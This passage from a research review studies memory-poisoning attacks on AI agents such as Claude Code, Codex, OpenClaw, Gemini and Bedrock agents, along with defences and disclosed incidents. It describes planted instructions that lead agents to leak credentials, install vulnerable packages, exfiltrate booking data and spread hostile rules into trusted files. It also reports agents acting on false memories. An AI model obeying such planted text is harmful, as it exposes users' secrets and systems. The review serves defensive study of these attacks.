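The later-influence rate counts only cases in which the agent had stored the entry. Multiplying it by the write rate for each kind of text and averaging the results gives an end-to-end rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. The gap between these end-to-end rates is much wider than the gap between the agents' write rates.

The researchers give two reasons for the difference: Hermes has a looser policy on what to save, and it loads its memory automatically. OpenClaw also loads memory automatically, which weakens the second reason, but the write rates support the first. Hermes stored a little over twice as many entries as OpenClaw when given explicit commands, and nearly eight times as many when given plain false facts, which the agent has to decide unprompted to save. The two agents differ in many other ways, though, so running Hermes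 with OpenClaw's saving instructions would be a more direct test.

Both agents ran only on GPT-OSS-120B. Given the harness-swapping results, another model may not behave the same way in either agent.

Using labelled blocks in place of real emails, Slack messages and web pages could have biased the results in either direction. The researchers told the agent to treat the blocks as untrusted, a mild defence that would lower the write rate. But the agent always saw the planted text, which would raise the rate, since in real use it might never have opened the page.

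### Rules in the prompt and marks around the document

*The Price of Safety (2026)* sorts defences by whether they act when an entry is written, when it is read or just before it affects a decision. The cheapest defences at the point of writing are changes to the prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four:

- A simple rule in the system prompt tells the model not to save things on the strength of outside content alone.
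- An optimised rule has the same purpose, but an automated search improved its wording against example attacks.
- Marking puts boundaries around the document, followed by a reminder that the text between them is untrusted. Researchers often call this spotlighting.
- The last defence combines the simple rule with marking.

They then ran an adaptive attack, repeating the search for an attack text with the defences in place, as a real attacker would after learning about the defences. Each pair of figures in the table gives the injection rates on behaviour goals, first for the original optimised attack and then for the adaptive one.

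| Model | Simple rule | Optimised rule | Marking | Simple rule and marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8 / 93.2 | 0.0 / 2.6 | 69.6 / 84.0 | 16.0 / 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 / 90.4 | 1.2 / 15.2 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0 / 6.6 | 0 for both attacks | 0 for both attacks | 0 for both attacks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 for both attacks | 0 for both attacks | 0 for both attacks | 0.0 / 0.2 |
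| Kimi K2.6 | 86.6 / 98.8 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.4 / 96.6 | 0.4 / 25.2 | 78.8 / 67.4 | 68.2 / 56.4 |

The simple rule stopped the attack completely on Gemini but had almost no effect on the GPT models, Kimi and DeepSeek. A developer who tested such a rule on Gemini and then switched to another model could lose nearly all the protection without noticing.

The optimised rule worked very well against the attack it was built for. Once the attacker adapted, Kimi's rate rose tenfold to 64.6% and DeepSeek's reached 25.2%. Marking was more robust on Kimi but failed on DeepSeek even before the attacker adapted.

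Even the adaptive figures probably understate the worst case. In several cases the adaptive attack did worse than the original, even though it was designed to beat the defence. This is probably because the search ran against a different, smaller model, so the attack was adapted to the defence but not to each target. With marking in place, moving the planted text to another part of the document also raised Kimi's injection rate on behaviour goals from 3% to as much as 61%.

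The researchers also checked whether the two prompt rules stopped people from saving things. Across 840 direct requests to remember something, the models called the memory tool 99.9% of the time, and what they stored matched the request in 95.1% of cases. But none of these tests included a document or measured useful entries that a model saves without being asked.

That gap matters because the optimised rule allows the model to save something only if the user's own message explicitly asks for it. In the two collections of ChatGPT logs, fewer than one entry in twenty followed a request that researchers could detect. A product that obeyed the rule strictly would not save most of the entries that ChatGPT used to save. Some makers might accept that, but it is a large change to the product, and the test didn't measure what would be lost.

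### Scanners and text that contains no command

Pulipaka and colleagues used language models to scan outside text for hostile passages before the assistant reads it, so that software could cut them out. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, flagged practically every hostile document and no clean ones, and located the passage more than 95% of the time. Smaller models missed up to a third of hostile documents. But the test used twenty fixed templates, apparently all built around some form of instruction, and no attacker adapted to the scanner.

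Dash and colleagues got much worse results with four published defences against prompt injection. PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model, had the best balance, catching 67.67% of hostile inputs and wrongly flagging 1.00% of clean ones. It detected 84.44% of planted text with recognisable commands, but only 42.50% of text that read like an ordinary fact or a record of past work. The other three also did worse on text without commands, and two of them flagged about half of clean inputs.

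Retraining or adapting the detectors helped little. After retraining, PIGuard, a small classifier, caught 46.66% of attacks written without commands, up from 18.34%, but it missed slightly more of the attacks with commands and raised more false alarms. The adapted version of PromptArmor caught fewer attacks overall than the original.

Even a 1% false alarm rate is a burden if hostile documents are rare. Suppose an assistant reads 10,000 documents and 10 are hostile. PromptArmor would catch about 7 of them and wrongly flag about 100 others. If the system blocks every flagged document, users lose about 100 good ones. If it asks the user about each one instead, most of the warnings will be false, and people may stop reading them.

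Ordinary false statements are harder to screen out than hidden commands. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested Aegis, an open-source memory layer that Karunanidhi's own company develops. Aegis puts every entry through four stages of automatic screening, which caught 83.2% of text with hidden commands. Karunanidhi then had a model write false statements about things a user might later ask, such as how many playlists they have, and submitted them as 360 entries, none of which the screening refused.

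The false entries made up only 1.2% of the store, but with them in place the share of questions answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%. The result is unfavourable to Karunanidhi's own product, so there is little reason to suspect exaggeration. However, Karunanidhi assumed that the attacker knew what the user would ask. The test also sent the entries straight to the memory layer, so it measured the screening and not whether an agent would have chosen to save them.

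Karunanidhi argues convincingly that no scanner that looks only at the text could do much better, because the wording of a sentence about the number of playlists doesn't show whether it is true. To check it, the scanner would need the correct number, and if that were already available, the assistant would have little need to store it in memory.

### Recording where an entry came from

A memory entry's origin may help identify it as false even if its wording can't. The harness can usually determine whether text came from the user, a web page or a tool, and it can store that source with the entry.

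The label works best when the content can't override it. According to *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help? (2026)*, an attacker can earn a high trust score by sounding confident if the system judges trust from the text. The paper's remedy is to cap the score:

trust = min(*p*, *c*)

Here *p* is the trust due to the source and *c* is the trust the content seems to deserve. If a web page rates 0.2 and a persuasive sentence on it rates 0.9, the entry gets 0.2.

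If an agent summarizes a web page in its own words, the label marking the content as untrusted can be lost, and a later system may treat the summary as the agent's own work. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning (2026)* proposes that anything derived from untrusted content should inherit its label, and that entries with this label should not be able to cause actions. An attacker might also plant the same claim in several places to imitate independent agreement, so counting sources is not enough to show that a claim is reliable.

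A label showing where a memory entry came from does not establish whether the entry is true. Most web pages an agent reads are not deceptive, and users can paste in their own mistakes. A tool that refused every entry from outside would be hard to poison, but it would also fail to save useful information. Codex's optional rule against threads that used the web has the same drawback.

### No test of a person approving the entry

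Pulipaka et al. and Dash et al. both tested systems that stored an entry as soon as the model or manager decided to write it, without anyone seeing the wording first. The live ChatGPT and Claude sites also don't ask for approval of ordinary memories. Hermes has an approval setting, but it is off by default, and the experiment used default settings. Karunanidhi's screening was automatic.

*Hidden in Memory* did not test user confirmation. Several of its prompt defences tell the model not to save document content unless the user confirms it, but the user in these tests sent only one message and never had the chance to confirm. The researchers also state that they did not systematically evaluate users reviewing their memories as a defence. The name of the simple attack, "User Review", refers to the invented review in the document, not to users reviewing their memories.

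In one MPBench attack, planted text caused the agent to treat the user's next "yes" to an ordinary question in the chat as permission to save something else. This was the most successful way of writing to OpenClaw's memory, with a success rate of 67.89%. A "yes" in conversation is therefore a poor substitute for a dialog that shows the user the entry to be saved.

The tests in *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) are closer to how people give permission without meaning to. The user's task explicitly asks the agent to adopt a working convention, and in most cases outside material supplies a hostile one. In the paper's illustration, an imported note changes who receives a reimbursement, and the agent keeps this as its default for later expense summaries. A user who says "follow the team's conventions" has given the agent some permission, but not permission to pay a stranger.

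The injection rates therefore apply most directly to tools that write without asking. For a tool with a confirmation step, they indicate how often a hostile entry would reach the user for approval. The rate at which such entries are stored is roughly

*s* = *i* × *a*

where *i* is the injection rate and *a* is the share of hostile entries that people approve. With GPT-5.5's 99.8%, an approval rate of one in ten would leave about 10% of attacks successful, and nine in ten would leave about 90%. Nobody has measured *a* for memory entries. Yan's experiment with agents' other actions, in which people had approved most of the overreach, suggests that it could be high.

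How often people reject hostile entries probably also depends on the subject. Most people would reject an entry saying they have a disease they don't have, even though no scanner could tell it was false. They would find it much harder to judge an entry about a company's login page or the correct address for backups, because they may have asked the agent to look up such details. To measure this, researchers could give people a day's real work with an agent, mix hostile entries of both kinds among useful ones, and count how many of each kind they approve.

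## Experiments on what agents do with stored text when they read it back

A hostile entry in a memory store does no harm until an agent reads it. The agent may then obey it, ignore it, delete it or copy it somewhere else, and the agent's response can affect later sessions as well as the current one.

### Harmful rules planted in Claude Code and Codex files

Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, skipped the write step and put harmful rules directly into an agent's files. They built a workspace for a fictional software engineer. The harness loaded some of the workspace's files automatically, and those files told the agent to read others. The agent then received ordinary tasks, such as adding a search algorithm to a small code library. The attacker controlled the text in one file, but not the model, the harness or the user's request. This could happen to a real user who copies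 a ready-made CLAUDE.md from a public repository without reading all of it.

There were three rules, each in a different file:

- **Credential exposure:** add code to every new program file that reads and prints the user's private login key. This rule was in an automatically loaded CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md.
- **Unsafe installation:** install an old version of a package with known security flaws. This was in a file of coding preferences that the agent reads on demand.
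- **Brand promotion:** recommend a particular credit card in any financial advice. This was in a file of general behaviour rules, also read on demand.

The table shows how often each rule worked in a single session. Haiku and Opus ran in Claude Code, and the GPT models ran in Codex.

| Planted rule | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential exposure | 80% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
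| Unsafe installation | 100% | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Brand promotion | 10% | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Mean | 63.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% | 60.0% |

Each cell covers only ten trials, so the zeros are weak evidence of safety. A rule that worked a quarter of the time would still fail in all ten trials about 6% of the time. Because each goal had its own file, the table can't show whether a rule is more dangerous in a file that loads automatically.

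The stronger model in each family always refused to expose the key but usually installed the unsafe package, probably because the instruction looked like normal project set-up. GPT-5.2 never installed the package, but it treated the instruction as legitimate and just didn't run the command, so its zero isn't a sign of caution.

### Whether the rules survive into later sessions

The researchers also ran sequences of three sessions. The first and third sessions had tasks that could trigger a planted rule, and the second had an unrelated task. They measured persistence as the share of sequences in which the planted text was still in the memory files at the end.

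When both triggering tasks tested the same rule, Haiku's credential exposure rate rose from 60% in the first task to 100% in the second. The first session had often left a program file containing the key-reading code, and Haiku seemed less suspicious once the project contained an example. Deleting the rule from CLAUDE.md at that point would not have removed the harmful code. For unsafe installation, the rates for both Haiku and GPT-5.5 fell from 80% to 10%, at least for Haiku because the package was already installed.

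In other sequences the two tasks tested different rules. These are the averages over all six ordered pairs:

| Model | Attack success | Both rules still present at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 52.5% | 81.7% |
| Opus 4.7 | 18.3% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.5% | 23.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.6% | 40.0% |

Opus had the lowest success rate and the highest persistence. All of its failures involved the unsafe package, which it installed in 70–80% of trials in three of the four sequences that included that rule. In the fourth, the credential rule came first and Opus never installed the package. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the credential rule, an obvious attack, made the model suspicious of other text. But Opus still installed the package 70% of the time after refusing the brand rule, so general suspicion can't be the whole explanation.

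### Deleting a planted rule, moving it or leaving it for the user

Opus's persistence was high because it usually left text in place even after recognising it as hostile. In the brand trials, it typically warned the user, ignored the rule, recommended deleting the lines and asked whether to do so. In the repeated test, the rule remained at the end of nine out of ten sequences. If the user misses the warning, the next session reads the same file, and may do so with a weaker model, for example because the user is close to a usage limit. Opus left the credential rule in place every time, and Haiku obeyed that rule in most trials.

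Other models edited the files themselves. Haiku removed the brand rule in four of ten repeated sequences, and GPT-5.2 removed it in five. Both GPT models usually replaced the credential rule with a new one against exposing secrets.

GPT-5.2 also made harmful use of its freedom to edit. It didn't recognise the installation rule as hostile and moved it from the preferences file into AGENTS.md, which loads at the start of every session. It then told the user to install the package. The success table records this behaviour as 0%, even though the rule ended up in a more trusted file than the one the attacker had put it in.

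An agent with permission to edit its memory can clean it, but can also spread a fault that it doesn't recognise. Making the agent wait for the user avoids worsening the fault but leaves it for the next session. The test workspace's behaviour file told agents to update their own files and never to ask first, which pushed them towards editing. Agents with ordinary instructions might delete and move less text.

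Gadgil and colleagues recommend explicit review of changes to the most influential files. That would probably have caught GPT-5.2's move, but it would also have delayed Haiku's deletions. A harness could instead stop loading a flagged line until the user decides what to do with it, which would protect the next session without deleting the line. Keeping the line matters because some odd rules are genuine. For example, a company may need an old package version. An experiment in which every planted rule is hostile can't show how often an agent would delete such a rule.

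### How planted text spreads through later writes

Planted text can also spread without anyone asking the agent to tidy its files. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) put a hostile instruction into one tool result and then followed an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna through the rest of a series of tasks. They repeated this with five memory systems that save material after every session. An automated search then improved the instruction's wording for each system. Each pair of figures below gives the result for the original wording first and the improved wording second.

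| Memory system | Later tasks in which the system retrieved planted text | Retrievals that led the agent to act on it | Retrievals that included copies made by later writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% / 93% | 23% / 47% | 40% / 63% |
| Graphiti | 33% / 31% | 23% / 30% | 18% / 37% |
| Letta | 65% / 72% | 24% / 64% | 23% / 54% |
| Mem0 | 57% / 72% | 14% / 29% | 22% / 46% |
| Memora | 86% / 93% | 24% / 32% | 38% / 52% |

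In four of the systems, agents acted on the original text about a quarter of the times they retrieved it. The text did less damage overall in Graphiti, mainly because the system retrieved it less often. Graphiti returns short facts about how things are related, and in one run the researchers inspected, those facts left out an instruction that the store had kept in full.

The last column matters most for cleanup. If an agent obeys a planted instruction to copy an outsider on its emails, the record of that session describes it doing so, and the memory system may save this as an ordinary habit. The researchers left retrieved memories out of each session record, so the new entries came from what the agent did and wrote, or from the memory system's rewriting. A user who deletes the original entry may therefore leave several others that support it.

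The attack weakened when the researchers first loaded about 50 ordinary conversations and mixed tasks from several domains. Every system retrieved the planted text less often than on the same tasks without that history. Letta's agent never acted on the text, but Memora's agent still did at least once in 45% of runs, so a long history does not reliably protect against the attack.

### GitHub's test with deliberately false entries

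Each repository fact stored by Copilot cites lines of code, so its agents can check the fact against a source outside the memory store, which most of these systems don't allow. To test this, GitHub planted entries that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. GitHub reported in January 2026 that agents noticed the contradiction in every case and stored a corrected version. It didn't publish the entries or the number of cases, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

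Editing is safer in this setting than in the synthetic workspace because an agent that rewrites a fact about a file can check the new wording against the file. GPT-5.2 had nothing to check the installation rule against.

The test leaves out rules that are misleading but have accurate citations, like the earlier one about the two time limits. A more dangerous entry might say that a project turns off certificate checks when it connects to internal services, and cite a line in a test helper that does turn them off. An agent that checked the citation might then turn off the checks in the live product. An outsider could even write the line that a later memory cites, if the maintainers merged the outsider's code.

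The test also came before Copilot stored user preferences, which have no code to check them against. Karunanidhi's point about the limits of screening text alone also applies to these preferences. Code provides outside evidence of what a program does, but much less of what its developers want.

GitHub also measured whether memory made its agents more useful. In trials, working developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Positive feedback on the review agent's comments was 77% with memory and 75% without. Both differences were statistically significant, though the second is small. GitHub separately tested the review agent on past pull requests, using a store deliberately filled with memories from abandoned branches. Memory still improved the agent's precision by 3% and its recall by 4%. Copilot evidently copes well with ordinary clutter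 in its memory, but these tests didn't measure how it responds to plausible memories written to mislead it.

### Why outside text reached some stores and not others

Gadgil and colleagues inserted the rules by hand, partly because their early attempts to get agents to write them had mostly failed. Outside text rarely led the agents to change their own trusted files, even though the workspace included instructions to save useful information from any source. By contrast, Pulipaka and colleagues' optimised attack got nearly every entry about the user into the GPT models' memory. The two studies differed in the attacker's effort, the models and the stores, so their findings are compatible.

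The attempts on CLAUDE.md and similar files in *Bad Memory* were informal, and the paper does not report how many there were. The closest comparison is the simple attack on chat-style memory, which also failed at least 95% of the time on the GPT and Claude models. Attacks on chat-style memory reached high success rates only after an automated search for better wording, which the *Bad Memory* experiment did not include.

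In *When Malicious Instructions Persist*, Huang, Zhang and Jia (2026) ran Claude Code with DeepSeek and Qwen models instead of Claude. Text they wrote by hand in the user's voice got into persistent memory in 66.9% of trials, so the Claude Code program alone is not enough to keep such text out. The model's own caution probably explains much of why the earlier attack failed. This fits the finding that the simple attack on chat-style memory also worked on DeepSeek.

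The way the text arrived also affected how often it was stored. Claude Code stored plain text 91.4% of the time, compared with 61.9% for PDFs and 47.5% for images. Plain text went straight into the agent's task, while the agent usually had to open PDFs and images with a tool. An agent has less reason to distrust a request written in the user's voice when it is part of the user's own message.

A chat assistant's memory tool is meant for saving facts about the user, so a false preference looks like normal content. A model may treat a file of standing instructions as more privileged and be slower to change it. A system that processes every session for storage does not judge whether text belongs in the store. Four of the five systems in *MemoryDojo* kept at least part of the original planted text in about 98% of runs or more.

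The failed attempts do not establish that outsiders cannot write to the memory of Claude Code and Codex. The researchers tried to change only the files that users curate and can see, not the notes that Claude Code manages for itself. A fair test would aim an optimised attack at both kinds of file, with the Claude and GPT models that people normally use.

### Ranking and screening memories before the model reads them

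If some hostile entries will always get in, a system needs a defence when it reads its memory. *The Price of Safety* describes systems that rank retrieved memories by trust, filter out suspicious ones, or answer from each passage separately and then combine the answers.

Karunanidhi tested ranking by trust in Aegis. Leaving out some smaller terms, the score of a memory *m* for a query *q* is

score(*m*) = *w*ₛ × sim(*q*, *m*) + *w*ₜ × τ(*m*)

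where sim is the similarity to the query and τ is the trust due to the source: 0 for an untrusted source and 0.7 for the user's own conversation. An untrusted entry therefore outranks a trusted one when its lead in similarity is greater than 0.7 × *w*ₜ / *w*ₛ. With the default weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, that threshold is 0.175. The false entries repeated the wording of likely questions, which gave them a lead of about 0.32. The defence made no measurable difference, with 31.7% of questions answered correctly against 30.0% without it.

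Raising the trust weight to 0.35 and lowering the similarity weight to 0.45 moved the threshold to 0.544. Accuracy under attack rose to 47.5%, but only because the system shut out all untrusted text. In a test with no attack, where the correct answers came from untrusted sources, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%. A user who had asked an assistant to remember a booking reference from an airline's email would have lost it. Karunanidhi proposes capping the share of retrieved text that may come from untrusted sources, but hasn't tested this.

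Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, use a second model to screen each retrieved memory. Their attacks reach an office assistant by email or calendar invitation. In one, a message falsely states that a colleague's address has changed, and the assistant later sends mail to the attacker. Their screen, part of a defence called AM-Sentry, drops a memory for any of four reasons:

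- It isn't directly relevant to the current request.
- It contains instructions or rules of behaviour, unless the source is trusted.
- It makes claims that the system can't verify and comes from an untrusted outsider.
- It contradicts information from a trusted source.

Without a defence, about 98% of the attacks got into memory and about 60% took effect. With the screen and the strictest of three saving policies, average attack success was below 12% on three of the four models tested and 20% on the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B. The defence reduced answer accuracy only slightly. For one memory system, a standard accuracy score fell by at most about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

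How much of this protection came from the screen is hard to tell, because Torres and colleagues always combined it with a saving policy. Under the strictest policy alone, the three stronger models stored 15% of the attacks. If 60% of those entries had taken effect, the attack success rate would have been around 9% even without the screen. The screen clearly helped more on Llama, where the same policy let 77% of the attacks into memory. The defence has no formal guarantee, and the researchers didn't test it against attackers who knew about it. It would be awkward to apply to CLAUDE.md, which consists mostly of instructions and usually doesn't record who wrote each line.

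A reminder in the prompt is easier to add but did much less to stop rules already in memory. Huang and colleagues told agents not to save rules from outside sources without the user's confirmation, and to ask before a stored rule led them to disclose information. In Claude Code, the reminder cut the share of hostile PDFs that got a rule into memory from 83.3% to 6.7%. Once a rule was in memory, however, it worked in 96.7% of trials with or without the reminder.

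### A guarantee for stores that several people share

In a company-wide store, one employee's false entry can affect everyone's answers. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) uses two mechanisms to put a mathematical limit on that risk.

The first defense is a signature. A server uses a secret key to sign every entry that arrives through the normal write path, and the system ignores entries without a valid signature. This stops someone who has broken into the database but doesn't have the key, and it cut the success rate of such attacks from at least 93% to zero. It doesn't stop false entries that come from a legitimate user or from the agent itself, because the server signs those too.

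The second mechanism limits the influence of any single entry. The system retrieves 20 candidates, draws five at random and has the model answer from those. It does this five times. A judge model then labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label decides which answer the user receives. If one of the 20 entries is false, the chance that a draw leaves it out is

*p* = C(19, 5) / C(20, 5) = 0.75

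where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* entries from *n*. The false entry can win a majority only if it is in at least three of the five draws, and the probability of that is

Σ C(5, *i*) × 0.25^*i* × 0.75^(5 − *i*), for *i* = 3 to 5, which is about 10.4%.

The attack succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials. In a more realistic test, where the attacker only talked to the agent and the agent wrote the false entry itself, the success rate fell from 65.3% to 5.3%.

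The limit weakens quickly as false entries accumulate, rising from 40.2% with two among the 20 candidates to 68.4% with three. An employee could add three by saving the same claim in different words, so Sharma recommends capping how much each user can write and checking for near-duplicates. The calculation also depends on the judge. Each question in the experiment had a specified false answer, but a judge in a live system might be unable to identify which of two expense limits is the real one.

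Each query takes ten model calls instead of one, and the random draws can also hide true information. If only one of the 20 entries contains the right answer, that entry too appears in at least three of the five draws just 10.4% of the time. Sharma measured a drop from 90% to 85% correct on ordinary questions, but in a store with only ten legitimate entries. The method is therefore best suited to facts that several entries support, and a company would need another way to protect a fact recorded only once.

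## Case reports: disclosed flaws and observed misuse of memory stores

Security researchers have inserted false or hostile text into the memory of several released products, usually on their own machines and accounts. Since early 2026, they have also found companies and attackers trying to do this to other people. The researchers' demonstrations are better documented because they could watch the whole attack, while reports of attempts on other people usually don't include the result.

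### An installation script that rewrote Claude Code's memory

The best-documented case is a demonstration by Idan Habler and Amy Chang of Cisco. A user asks Claude Code to set up a repository. Claude offers to install the packages the project needs, and the user approves the command and accepts the trust dialog. The package manager npm lets packages run their own scripts during installation, and one of these scripts carries out the attack.

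The script overwrote the `MEMORY.md` index of every project on the machine. It also added a hook to the user's global settings. A hook is a command that runs before each prompt, and its output goes into the context window. Another change turned on auto memory at each launch in case the user had turned it off.

Claude Code keeps separate notes for each repository, but the same user owns all the folders, so a script running under that user's account can write to any of them. The user had approved two dialogs, but neither showed the text that would end up in memory. Requiring confirmation for Claude's own memory writes wouldn't have helped, because Claude didn't make this one.

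The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of the index into the system prompt. The researchers planted a harmless instruction to start every reply with a certain phrase, and Claude always complied. They then planted bad security advice and asked where to keep an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to a service. Claude recommended a source file that would be committed with the rest of the code, and gave no warning.

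The first test doesn't establish Cisco's conclusion that Claude treated memory as a system-level instruction, since a model would probably also follow a harmless formatting request in an ordinary message. The hook was a second way for planted text to enter the context window, and Cisco doesn't separate the hook's effect from that of the memory files.

In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Habler calls the method MemoryTrap and warns that one poisoned memory might spread to other users and to subagents. Cisco's post shows a poisoned memory spreading across projects and sessions on one machine.

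### What version 2.1.50 changed

After Cisco reported the problem, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in Claude Code 2.1.50. This changed how much authority the text has when it reaches the model, but Claude Code still loads the index at the start of a session. Cisco expects the change to reduce the risk significantly but doesn't report repeating the API key test on the new version. It also doesn't describe any change that would stop an installation script from editing the files or adding a hook.

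Anthropic told Cisco that it regards the user of the machine as fully trusted, along with any scripts running as the user, which are allowed by design to change settings and memories. It added that the attack requires an untrusted repository and that users are responsible for checking what they install. OpenClaw's developers similarly hold that anyone who can edit their agent's memory files has already crossed the trust boundary, so they consider such reports out of scope.

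This argument is reasonable about the break-in itself, since a hostile script with the user's permissions could steal keys or alter source code without touching memory. It is weaker about what happens afterwards. A developer who finds and removes the bad package may not think to read the agent's notes, and a sentence about where to keep API keys doesn't look like malware.

When a memory store is kept in local files, the operating system's permissions help determine who can write to it. Claude Code's permission modes cover the agent's edits, but an editor extension or package script running under the same account isn't subject to them. Cisco's script could not have reached the other projects' notes if the installation had run in a container without access to the user's home folder.

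Malware already exploits this kind of access. According to SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*, a worm called Miasma put the same malicious program into seven configuration files, including ones for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and VS Code. These files hold command-running settings rather than memories, but a program that can write to them can often write to an agent's notes too.

### Planted instruction files in a Downloads folder and a pull request

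Websites can save a file to a user's Downloads folder without asking, and a coding agent started there may read a file named `AGENTS.md` as its instructions. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the company Forever Security found such a file on a customer's computer, though nobody knew how it had got there. The file was aimed at Codex and contained instructions to install a malicious package, but Forever's software stopped the attempt.

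Codex follows an `AGENTS.md` file only in a folder it trusts, but it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. In Forever's tests, mostly with a harmless stand-in for the malware, Codex followed the file in more than 90% of attempts. It first changed its own settings, which apply to the whole computer, so a file that should have affected one folder gained user scope and the attacker's command ran in every later session. Claude Code was more resistant, but a file the researchers wrote for it led Claude to make a harmful settings change about half the time.

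OpenAI and Anthropic could make their harnesses ignore instruction files in Downloads, or show the user a new one before loading it. Forever argues that the companies have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed, but that excuses them too easily.

A shared instruction file can also reach an agent before anyone has accepted it into the project. *hackerbot-claw* (Varun Sharma, 2026) describes an automated GitHub account that attacked at least seven public repositories in February and March 2026. In one, it opened a pull request that replaced the project's `CLAUDE.md`. The maintainers hadn't merged the change, but their automatic review loaded the proposed version into Claude Code. The new version contained instructions for the agent to deface the README, commit the change and post a fake approval.

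Claude refused and warned the maintainers. It refused again when a second pull request presented the instructions as review guidelines. The review could also run only a short list of permitted commands, which would have blocked the edits even if Claude had attempted them. Anthropic's documentation already warned against the setting that let any GitHub user start the review. In its reviews, Claude recommended requiring a maintainer's approval for every change to `CLAUDE.md`. This would protect later sessions, but not a review that reads the file before the maintainer does.

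### Add-on skills and OpenClaw's startup files

People who use OpenClaw can install skills written by strangers from a public marketplace, ClawHub. In February, the security company Snyk (2026) scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and another directory and confirmed 76 malicious payloads designed to steal credentials, open backdoors or send data out. Snyk advises users to check `MEMORY.md` and `SOUL.md`, the file that defines the agent's character, because malicious skills can alter them. It doesn't identify any of the 76 as having altered either file.

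VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) names devinism, a self-described "benign memetic virus", as a skill that prompts the user to run an installer. The installer adds reminders to `SOUL.md` and `AGENTS.md`, which OpenClaw loads every time it runs. Deleting the skill may leave those lines in place. The user approves the changes only by running the installer, and can do so without reading what it will add.

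Another audit, *ClawdPwned*, rated 49 of 2,556 OpenClaw skills as likely malicious and reported that one of them, wake-up-skill, poisons the agent's memory. VirusTotal examined wake-up, a skill by the same publisher, and thought its content looked like an art project or social experiment. But the skill adds a file, `HEARTBEAT.md`, that makes the agent contact an outside server every four hours for new instructions. Whoever runs the server could replace harmless instructions with hostile ones at any time.

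An attacker can change `HEARTBEAT.md` without using a skill. The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) mentions a demonstration in which OpenClaw added an attacker's instructions to the file after a user asked it to summarise a web page.

ClawHub responded to the February findings by adding automated scans that block skills flagged as malicious. Between February and May, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that the scans had not blocked. OpenClaw banned the accounts involved.

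### Rehberger's false facts in ChatGPT and Gemini

When an attacker supplies only a document, makers can't object that the machine was already compromised. The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated attacks of this kind on chat assistants before most current memory designs existed. In September 2024, he got ChatGPT to treat the user as 102 years old. Techzine reports that chatbot developers then restricted changes to long-term memory.

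Rehberger attacked Gemini's memory a few months later. According to *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, a 2025 post on his blog Embrace The Red, Gemini generally didn't use sensitive tools while processing untrusted material. The attack got round this by delaying the write. Hidden text in a document made Gemini end its summary with a question and an instruction to save some false facts if the user gave a certain short reply. When the user replied, Gemini treated the write as the user's request.

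Replies that worked as a trigger included "no". Gemini did not require the user to approve the entry, but it showed a notice with a link to the saved information. The false facts went into the account's saved info, so they had user scope. When Rehberger later asked about the user's age, Gemini gave the false age.

Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of the attack as low. The attack requires the user to open a hostile document and then continue the conversation. Neither is unusual, and an assistant often ends a summary by offering to do more. Rehberger had reported the underlying technique to Google more than a year before reporting the memory attack. On his blog, Embrace The Red, he recommended that Gemini ask for confirmation before saving a memory, at least when the conversation contains untrusted material. Google's ticket left open whether the product team would fix the flaw.

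Pulipaka and colleagues later tested a different attack on Gemini's live site and showed that outside text could still enter the memory store despite the restrictions.

### A web page in a Bedrock agent's session summary

In the Gemini attack, a notice and some odd text in the summary could have alerted the user. In 2025, Unit 42 demonstrated an attack that gave the user neither clue. The researchers attacked a travel assistant they had built with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for developers. They gave each user a separate memory, so the attack could affect only the person who triggered it.

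At the end of a session, Bedrock has a model summarise the conversation. It stores the summary for up to a year and adds it to the system instructions of later sessions. In the demonstration, the user gave the assistant a link to a web page containing invisible instructions written for the summarising model. The assistant therefore answered normally, and the instructions appeared only in the stored summary. When the user returned days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking and silently sent the details to an outside server.

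Bedrock's standard summary prompt probably made this easier. It tells the model never to forget any detail of the conversation, and the conversation the model receives includes the text of web pages the assistant has read.

Unit 42 doesn't consider this a flaw in Bedrock. Amazon replied that developers can prevent the attack by switching on Guardrails, Bedrock's content filter, with its policy against prompt attacks. Unit 42 had left Guardrails off and accepts that Bedrock's own protections can mitigate the attack. The demonstration therefore applies only to agents running without these protections, and it doesn't show how many developers have turned them on.

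### Links that ask an assistant to remember a company

The clearest evidence of attempts to manipulate ordinary users' memory stores involves businesses looking for customers. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts meant to influence the assistant's memory for promotional purposes. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All the companies were real businesses, and one was a security vendor.

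The link is typically behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts contained whole passages of marketing copy. Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made tools that their makers advertise as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

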